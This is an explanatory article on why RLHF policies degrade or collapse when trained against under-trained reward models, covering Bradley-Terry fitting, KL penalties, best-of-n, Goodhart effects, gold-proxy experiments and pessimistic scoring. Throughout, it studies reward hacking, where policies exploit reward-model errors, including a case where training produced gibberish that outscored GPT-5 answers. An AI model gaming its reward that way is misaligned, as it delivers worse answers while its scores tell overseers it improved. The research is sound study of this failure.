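# Reinforcement learning collapse when the reward model is under-trained

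## What is a reward model, and when is it under-trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People can usually say which of two answers is better, even when nobody could write a formula for a good one. RLHF collects these choices and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score, and the language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that score higher.

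A reward model trained on too little data gives high scores to some bad answers, and a language model trained against it for long enough learns to produce them. The scores keep rising while the answers get worse. In the worst runs, the answers become useless, which is called collapse.

### The pipeline

Much of the later work follows a recipe from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

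The work began with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between six and 36 comparisons. The researchers fitted the reward model to these comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model in this stage is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

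The last stages can repeat, each time using new comparisons of the latest policy's answers to train a new reward model. In practice, most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still presents fitting a reward model to pairwise choices as the standard first step in RLHF. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that developers now also train on verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as a known answer or a test suite. Many requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no such check.

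### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually itself a language model with a new last layer: instead of predicting the next word, it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer together. To connect these numbers with people's choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

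$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives step by step, this amounts to minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores answer $A$ at 1.5 and answer $B$ at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If the person chose $A$, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and the training step widens the gap a little. If the person chose $B$, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the step pushes the scores towards each other, with a gradient almost three times as large. A reward model that has learned nothing gives both answers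 the same score, so it always predicts 0.5 and has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is the baseline for judging any reward model's loss.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. Researchers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the comparisons themselves are also relative, since the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

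Even a good reward model does not predict every human choice. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split them into five groups and left one group out of training, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. An error rate above 25% is therefore normal, and much of it reflects disagreement among people.

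### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning could simply maximise the score. In practice researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the first term is the average score of its answers to the training prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward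 is subtracted per unit of KL divergence.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on training models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

The strength of this protection depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so a single point of undeserved reward can turn an answer that the reference model almost never gave into the trained model's usual answer.

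The usual algorithm for this stage has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO samples answers from the current policy and makes those that did better than expected more likely. It removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a narrow band around 1. This keeps each update small but, unlike the KL penalty, does not tie the policy to its starting point.

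### Best-of-n

There is a way to optimise against a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model's top scorer becomes the output. Only the ranking of the scores matters, and no learning algorithm can misbehave, so experimenters like it as a clean test of the reward model itself. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation, and the distance from the original model has a simple formula:

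$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score and giving each a percentile between 0 and 1. A random answer's percentile $u$ is uniformly distributed, while the percentile of the highest-scoring of $n$ random answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of the second density from the first is exactly the formula. It grows slowly with $n$, from 0.19 for $n = 2$ to 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

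The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers state it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence stays below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every $n$, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above assumes that the same answer never appears twice among the $n$ samples. That is nearly true when every answer is improbable, as with long texts, but false for a yes-or-no question.

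PPO and best-of-n can reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, a PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from its starting point than best-of-n did, though people judged the summaries to be of similar quality.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Finding the point at which higher scores stop meaning better answers requires measuring answer quality at many strengths of optimisation and for many reward models. Human labels are too expensive for that, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without human labellers.

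"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the score from InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained on these labels in place of human ones, with a tenth of the pairs kept back for testing. Their score is the proxy reward. The researchers optimised the policy against the proxy alone and tracked the gold score as they went, which only required running one more network. They could also vary the number of comparisons freely, so much of what researchers know about under-trained reward models comes from this design.

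The gold model is an imperfect copy of the contractors' judgement, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want. They also warn that results may not carry over to real settings because reward models resemble one another. If the proxy and gold models make the same mistake, the gold score will not show the damage. The labels are also cleaner than human ones, since the gold model never contradicts itself. Both simplifications probably make the proxy look better than it is, so a fall in gold reward is stronger evidence of harm than a steady gold reward is of safety.

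The design is still in use, for example in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which compares training methods by the gold scores of their summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues kept human comparisons and evaluated the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because the larger model might make the same errors as the smaller ones, they added a separate language model as a second judge.

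### Three shortages

"Under-trained" can mean that a reward model had too few comparisons, too few training steps, or too narrow a range of answers to compare.

With too few comparisons, a reward model cannot learn what people preferred about the answers they chose. In a small sample, the better answers may also happen to be longer or more polite, and the data can't show which of these qualities led people to choose them. At the extreme, the loss on new comparisons stays near the chance level of 0.69. The number of comparisons can overstate the amount of data, because comparisons from one ranking overlap. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, but each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, their reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt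 together.

"Under-trained" most naturally suggests too few training steps, so that training stopped before the network had absorbed the information in the comparisons. This is the easiest shortage to fix and seems rarely to be the real problem. Lambert reports that a single pass over the comparisons is the most common practice because further passes risk overfitting, and Gao and colleagues gained nothing from making four passes.

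It is harder to notice when a reward model's training data covers too narrow a range of answers. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Near-ties among 16 similar summaries must explain part of that. But the models' rankings also diverged more as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. The human comparisons had not determined how to score the answers that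 the policy was now giving.

A held-out test cannot reveal this shortage if its comparisons come from the same source as the training data. Adding more comparisons of the same kind may not fix it either. The direct fix is on-policy data, which consists of comparisons between answers from the policy being trained, or at least from a closely related model. Lambert reports that practitioners consider such data especially important, but says the need for it is not well documented.

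A reward model is under-trained, in the sense that matters for collapse, if its training data has too few comparisons or covers too narrow a range of answers. A range that is wide enough at the start of a run can become too narrow as the policy changes. A fixed reward model that is accurate on the supervised model's answers may be unreliable on the answers the policy gives ten thousand updates later.

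### Overoptimisation and collapse

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher proxy scores even on new prompts, but the higher scores no longer reflect better answers. The damage can be slight, since a policy just past its peak gold reward may still give better answers than the model it started from, and returning to an earlier checkpoint recovers the lost quality.

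Collapse is severe and lasting. Stiennon and colleagues show degradation that falls short of this. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. In samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250, posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a wish to take up gymnastics all produced summaries in the same garbled template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, and the summary ends with a misspelt plea for help. A reader could still tell roughly what each post was about.

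*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme collapse in which the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens (word-sized pieces of text), fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. The model was producing four tokens when it should have been writing code edits several lines long. The run used no learned reward model. The reward was pass or fail, and almost every attempt failed, so the algorithm received a batch of identical zeros and had nothing to learn from. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that maximising expected reward is enough by itself to narrow a policy onto a few outputs. Repetitive or empty answers are therefore enough to diagnose a collapse, but blaming the reward model also requires evidence that it was giving those answers high scores.

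## Why does training against a weak reward model make the policy worse?

Every reward model makes errors, and training favours answers that those errors score too highly. If the errors were unrelated to quality, the policy would still improve, but by less than its scores suggested. The policy gets worse when the reward model gives its highest scores to bad answers. An under-trained reward model is likely to do this because nothing in its training data rules such scores out.

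### Random errors shrink the gain

Suppose that an answer's proxy reward is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. Some answers score highly because they are good, and others because their error is large and positive. The top scorers are therefore worse, on average, than their scores. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) If $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected quality of

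$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s.$$

With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the factor is 0.8, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. A much worse reward model, with an error variance of 4, has a factor of 0.2, so the same score means an expected quality of only 0.6. Training against the worse model improves quality much less for the same gain in score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average because the factor is always positive.

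In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell. They conclude that either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or there was another cause. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the answers outside the range of the training data, where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where that helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. This explanation fits their curves, but they did not test it separately.

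### Rare exploits reverse it

A small calculation shows how few bad answers it takes to make the policy worse. True quality is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error variance is 0.25. One answer in 1,000 is an exploit, with a true quality of −5 but a higher proxy score than any ordinary answer. Best-of-$n$ returns an exploit whenever the $n$ samples contain one, and otherwise returns the answer with the highest proxy score.

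| $n$ | Chance of an exploit among the samples | Expected quality if there were no exploits | Expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.9 | −2.1 |

As $n$ increases, the proxy score keeps rising, but expected quality peaks at about 1.7 near $n = 50$. Quality falls below zero a little past $n = 400$, after which picking an answer at random would do better.

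An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the flaw. This reward model ranks about 85% of random pairs of ordinary answers correctly, and only one pair in 500 contains an exploit, so exploits lower its measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The training data may also lack exploits, since a set of 500 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing none. If there are many kinds of exploit, most kinds will be missing even from a much larger set.

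The effect of a weak reward model therefore depends on where its errors lie. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares simulated reward models that are wrong in different parts of the quality range. When the errors lie among the highest-scoring answers, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. A reward model that ranks the best answers correctly can guide training well even if it is unreliable about the rest.

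The size of an exploit's lead in proxy reward also matters, but only for some methods. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of only 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but its proxy reward is 0.64, which is 0.02 above the best answer's. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so even this small lead makes best-of-100 return the bad answer 87% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the actual scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the bad answer only 4% of the time, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82. The small lead matters much more when the penalty is very weak. At $\beta = 0.005$, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 69% of the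 time, and average acceptability falls to 0.55.

### Reinforcement learning repeats the selection

Best-of-n selects from the original model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning updates the model and then selects from the updated model's answers, so the effects of mild selection accumulate.

Suppose each round of training produces a policy whose answers are distributed exactly like best-of-10 samples from the previous policy. The second round then picks the best of ten answers that are each already the best of ten, which is equivalent to best-of-100 from the original policy. Three rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,000, even though no round compares more than ten answers. In the worked example, exploits make up 0.1% of answers at the start, 1% after one round, 10% after two, 63% after three and nearly 100% after four. Expected quality rises from 0 to 1.3 after one round and 1.6 after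 two, then falls to −2.1 after three.

Real training takes smaller steps, but it can also go further. An update that makes one exploit likelier usually does the same for similar answers, including some that the original model would practically never have written. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence of a PPO policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Under best-of-n, it grows only with $\log n$. Their largest best-of-n run used 60,000 samples and reached a divergence of about 10. The garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected came from a policy with a divergence of 250. By the best-of-n formula, reaching that divergence would take about $10^{109}$ samples. Part of it may have been unrelated to reward, since a policy can also drift in ways that leave its scores unchanged.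 Even so, the policy's text was far from anything in the comparisons used to train its reward model.

### Can the KL penalty contain the errors?

An exploit with a high enough score overcomes the penalty. If the exploit in the worked example scores 8, the optimal policy at $\beta = 2$ produces exploits 4% of the time and has an average quality of 0.25, a small improvement. Halving $\beta$ to 1 raises the exploit rate to 61%, and average quality collapses to −2.7. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, uses the formula for the optimal policy to predict which failures training will amplify.

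If extremely high scores are common enough, no penalty of this kind is sufficient. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed rewards, meaning rewards for which the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0.$$

Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal distributions. If the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. We can construct one by raising the total probability of all answers that score above some threshold $t$ to $c/t$. These answers then contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose, which approaches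 zero as $t$ grows. Suppose scores above $t$ have probability $t^{-3}$. Raising the total probability of answers that score above a million to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 in the example are as good as before. The training is useless but does no harm. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. The reference model gives the answers in question a total probability of $10^{-18}$, so training that learns from sampled answers would never find them unless intermediate answers led there step by step. Best-of-n is much less exposed to this problem because it would need about $10^{18}$ samples to find one such answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves more generally that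 the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have heavy tails. They sampled 16,000 answers from a chat model and scored them with a seven-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. They could search only a tiny part of the space of sequences, so this is weak evidence about extreme scores.

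Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. Yet Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are not independent of quality.

The paper illustrates this with a reward model whose scores are right on average at every level of quality. Quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly except those of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where its errors have a variance of 4. Under strong enough selection, the top scores all go to middling answers with large positive errors, and expected quality stops improving at 1, the top of the noisy band. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but its argument still holds.) If the noisy band instead covers answers with quality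 between −3 and −2, strong selection drives expected quality down to −2, even though the errors are still light-tailed and still average zero at every quality level. A reward model can therefore cause a collapse just by being less certain about bad answers than about good ones.

Other theoretical work also supports focusing on how errors relate to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and finds a case in which expected quality tends to zero as selection on the proxy grows stronger. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that optimisation generally remains useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error, but that in the worst cases expected quality falls without limit.

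### Scores where there are no comparisons

A network that has seen few bad answers should be expected to make large errors on them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a setting small enough to inspect. An agent moves between two rooms and earns true reward for staying in the inner one. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of the agent's own behaviour while the agent was learning. The agent soon spent its time in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little about the outer one, and the reward model scored some places there higher than anywhere the agent usually went. The agent still did well, but when the researchers froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch, many of them did much worse than the original, and some earned almost no true reward.

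A second experiment, in which agents learned to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run, varied the data while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The longer the agent trained between rounds of comparison, the better it ran, and the more the comparisons covered mainly good running. New agents trained on the resulting reward models did worse. The researchers suspect that a reward model fitted mostly to good behaviour gives poor guidance on bad behaviour. The effect did not appear in their small grid worlds, and neither task involves language.

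Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence about language in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their main target was an eight-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained a language model to earn high scores from it, but before scoring, they replaced every token in the output with another using a fixed permutation of the vocabulary, so fluent text reached the reward model as nonsense. The training used only the scores and had no KL penalty.

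The scrambled answers' average score rose from −18.15 at the start to +43.78 by the end. Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same 100 prompts averaged +17.48, and all 800 final test answers outscored their GPT-5 counterparts. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the highly rated text consisted of repeated programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. A second reward model, built on a different base, also scored gibberish higher than GPT-5's answers, by 14.81 to 8.12.

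Random tokens scored only −3.42 on the first reward model, so a developer who tested it on random strings would have concluded that it handles nonsense well. The errors are rare, and it took optimisation to find them. Some also depend on details that no person would think to check. In a variant of the attack that averaged +33.64, the first 1,792 tokens of an answer scored about +7, and adding the last 256 raised the score above +30.

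The experiment does not show that ordinary training ends in gibberish. A normal policy starts from fluent text, usually has a KL penalty, and would have to pass through many lower-scoring texts on the way. It does show that a reward model can be excellent on the answers people normally compare and still give absurd scores elsewhere, and that standard reinforcement learning can find those scores without any access to the reward model's internals. (The paper also cites Gao and colleagues as finding that more reward-model data makes overoptimisation worse. They found the opposite.)

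### A fitted score carries no measure of doubt

A reward model's score may rest on thousands of relevant comparisons or on none, and the policy's training treats both cases alike.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that more data does not always help. Their example has four answers that differ in two features. The first feature lowers true quality by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1.

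| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, so they give a precise estimate of the second feature's value. The only information about the first feature, which is harmful, comes from a single comparison of B with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge in that comparison picks the worse answer, B, about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted reward model assigns the harmful feature a positive value, and the policy chooses A or B instead of D. The expected loss of quality stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons of A with B the developers add.

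The error can also be large. For a single comparison, the loss $-\log\sigma(r_B - r_C)$ keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so only limits on the size of the weights or the length of training keep the gap finite. As a result, the feature that appears in the fewest comparisons can end up with the most extreme score.

A Bayesian estimate instead starts from a prior, which is a distribution of answer quality assumed before any comparisons. It scores each answer by its posterior mean, the answer's expected quality given the comparisons. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and that judges never err. An answer that has won its only comparison then scores 0.56, and one that has beaten nine others scores 1.54. An answer that nobody has compared scores 0, the average under the prior.

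Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this kind of score in a model from which they derive a scaling law for preference data. Write $T$ for the set of comparisons, $R_i$ for the gold reward of answer $i$, and $J$ for the answer the policy chooses. If the proxy is $\hat r(i;T) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T]$, then for every policy $\pi$ in their model

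$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_J] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(J;T)].$$

When the proxy reward is the posterior mean, the gold reward equals it on average, so raising the proxy reward also raises the gold reward and overoptimisation cannot occur. This is because the policy depends on the true rewards only through the comparisons, so its choice of an answer gives no further information about that answer's quality. Even the ordinary shortfall from random error disappears, because the posterior mean already includes the shrinking factor.

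### When does the equality fail?

Aouad and colleagues assume that the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The equality would hold without either assumption as long as the prior is correct, which is hard to ensure. In their model, an answer that nobody has compared gets the average score. But most of the strings that a language model would almost never write are far worse than its usual answers, so the average score is too high for them. That mistake is fairly harmless as long as known good answers still score higher. However, a realistic prior would also have to describe how the quality of one answer predicts the quality of another, which is what reward models get wrong when they extrapolate.

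The model also assumes that the policy starts out choosing blindly and has no other source of information about quality. A real policy has already learned a great deal from pretraining and human demonstrations, so the answers to which it assigns high probability tend to be good. If the reward model doesn't take that information into account, training can move the policy away from good answers because of a few comparisons. Gold reward may then fall while proxy reward rises, even though the reward model's scores are correct inferences from its own data.

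The equality also holds only if the choice of prompts is unrelated to both the rewards and the data, and if an answer has the same quality for every prompt it is relevant to. Training a reward model on requests for recipes and then using it on requests for legal advice would violate the first condition. The second condition is a simplification, and few real answers meet it.

The most basic problem is that reward models used in practice are not posterior means. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues train ordinary networks with one pass over the comparisons and the usual loss, which yields one of the many reward functions that fit the data. Averaging several comes closer to a posterior mean, unless they all make the same mistakes. The equality suggests that limited data need not cause a collapse, and that they do so because the fitted score does not reflect how limited the data are.

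### Pessimistic scores

Zhu and colleagues propose going below the average and scoring each answer at the lowest value that the comparisons still allow. They represent an answer $y$ by a list of features $\phi(y)$ and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of them. If $\hat\theta$ are the fitted weights and $v$ is a reference point, the pessimistic score is in essence

$$\hat\theta^\top(\phi(y)-v)\;-\;c\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi(y)-v)\big\|.$$

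The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction of feature space, and $c$ sets the level of confidence. The subtracted term is small for answers that differ from the reference point in directions the comparisons covered well, and large for the others.

With C as the reference point in the four-answer example, A and B both have very low lowest plausible values, regardless of the result of the single comparison, because they have the barely tested first feature. D differs from C only in the second feature, whose effect is known precisely from the data, so D keeps a score close to 0.1 and the policy chooses it. The loss of quality now shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows.

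The guarantee only requires the data to cover the best policy's answers well. Bad answers can be missing, because being absent from the data lowers their scores. Ordinary fitting needs evidence against every bad answer that training might reach, and for an open-ended task there is no realistic way to collect all of it in advance.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, extend the idea beyond reward functions that are weighted sums of features. They train the policy to do well under an adversarial reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy as little reward as possible. They prove that this policy can compete with any other policy whose answers the comparisons cover well. Like Zhu and colleagues, they attribute overoptimisation to limited data combined with a policy that moves away from that data.

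Neither result applies directly to the large networks that developers train. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly for a neural network, and for non-linear rewards their error bound includes a term that does not shrink to zero as data are added. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT works as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. But a pessimistic score penalises answers about which the comparisons provide little information, while the KL penalty applies to answers that the reference model rarely produces. These are the same answers only when the comparisons come from the reference model and are numerous enough to cover its outputs.

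## How much preference data does a reward model need, and of what kind?

Gao and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how the size of a reward model's training set affects the results of optimising a policy against it. They used their gold model in place of human judges.

### The course of a run

They began by looking for a formula that describes a single run. Write $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the policy's distance from its starting point, and $R(d)$ for the gain in gold reward at that distance. The formulas that fitted best were

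$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early rise in gold reward, and $\beta$ governs how strongly the curve then bends downwards. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The researchers tried several forms for each formula and kept the ones that fit the data, rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the gold scores well in new runs with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong for the first few updates.

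Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the gain is zero. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. A worse reward model with the same $\alpha$ but $\beta = 0.4$ peaks at a gain of 0.63, after 12 samples. At 1,400 samples, where the better model peaks, the worse one picks answers no better than random ones. A developer who tunes the amount of optimisation on a well-trained reward model and then uses the same amount with an under-trained one can lose the entire benefit.

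The decline is more gradual under reinforcement learning. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt varies erratically as the number of samples grows. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge.

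### A floor of about 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues used a 12-million-parameter reward model in their main experiments on data size. For best-of-n, they also trained every combination of reward-model size and data size. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. The researchers could not describe this effect with a simple law, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward-model size.

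Reward models of every size had a loss close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them hardly improved the gold reward. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. However, larger models did not need much less data than small ones to start improving. This surprised the researchers because it contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they warn that it may be an artefact of their set-up.

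A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons also receives few training updates, so the poor results might have come from stopping too early. To check, the researchers trained reward models for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons and compared them with reward models trained for one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons.

| Training data | Passes | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement on chance (0.693) |
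|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Extra passes over the same data made no difference to the gold reward after optimisation, but training on four times as much data for the same number of updates made a large difference.

Repeating the same data can help a reward model when the learning rate is very low. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models and tested them on a new benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. A second pass over 270,000 comparisons raised the average score from 57.2 to 60.1 with a very low learning rate, but lowered it from 55.6 to 52.9 with a rate 20 times higher. A reward model can therefore be short of training steps when each step is tiny, and a developer can find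 and fix that without collecting more data. Scores also fell when the researchers trained on only part of their data, so reward models were still benefiting from additional comparisons far above 2,000.

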